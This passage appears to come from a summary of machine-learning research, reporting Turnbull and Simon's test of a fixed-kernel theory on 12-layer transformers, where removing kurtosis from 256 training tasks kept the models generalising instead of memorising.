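Turnbull and Simon also tested the theory on 12-layer transformers trained with Adam, which can learn features. The theory predicts that a model memorises its training tasks by using departures from a Gaussian in their distribution. The researchers kept the number of tasks at 256 and removed one such departure, the excess of extreme values measured by kurtosis. Transformers trained on these tasks kept solving new ones throughout training, while those trained on ordinary Gaussian draws began to memorise. The fixed-kernel theory therefore predicted what the transformers would learn first, but the experiment did not test whether it predicts how long they take.
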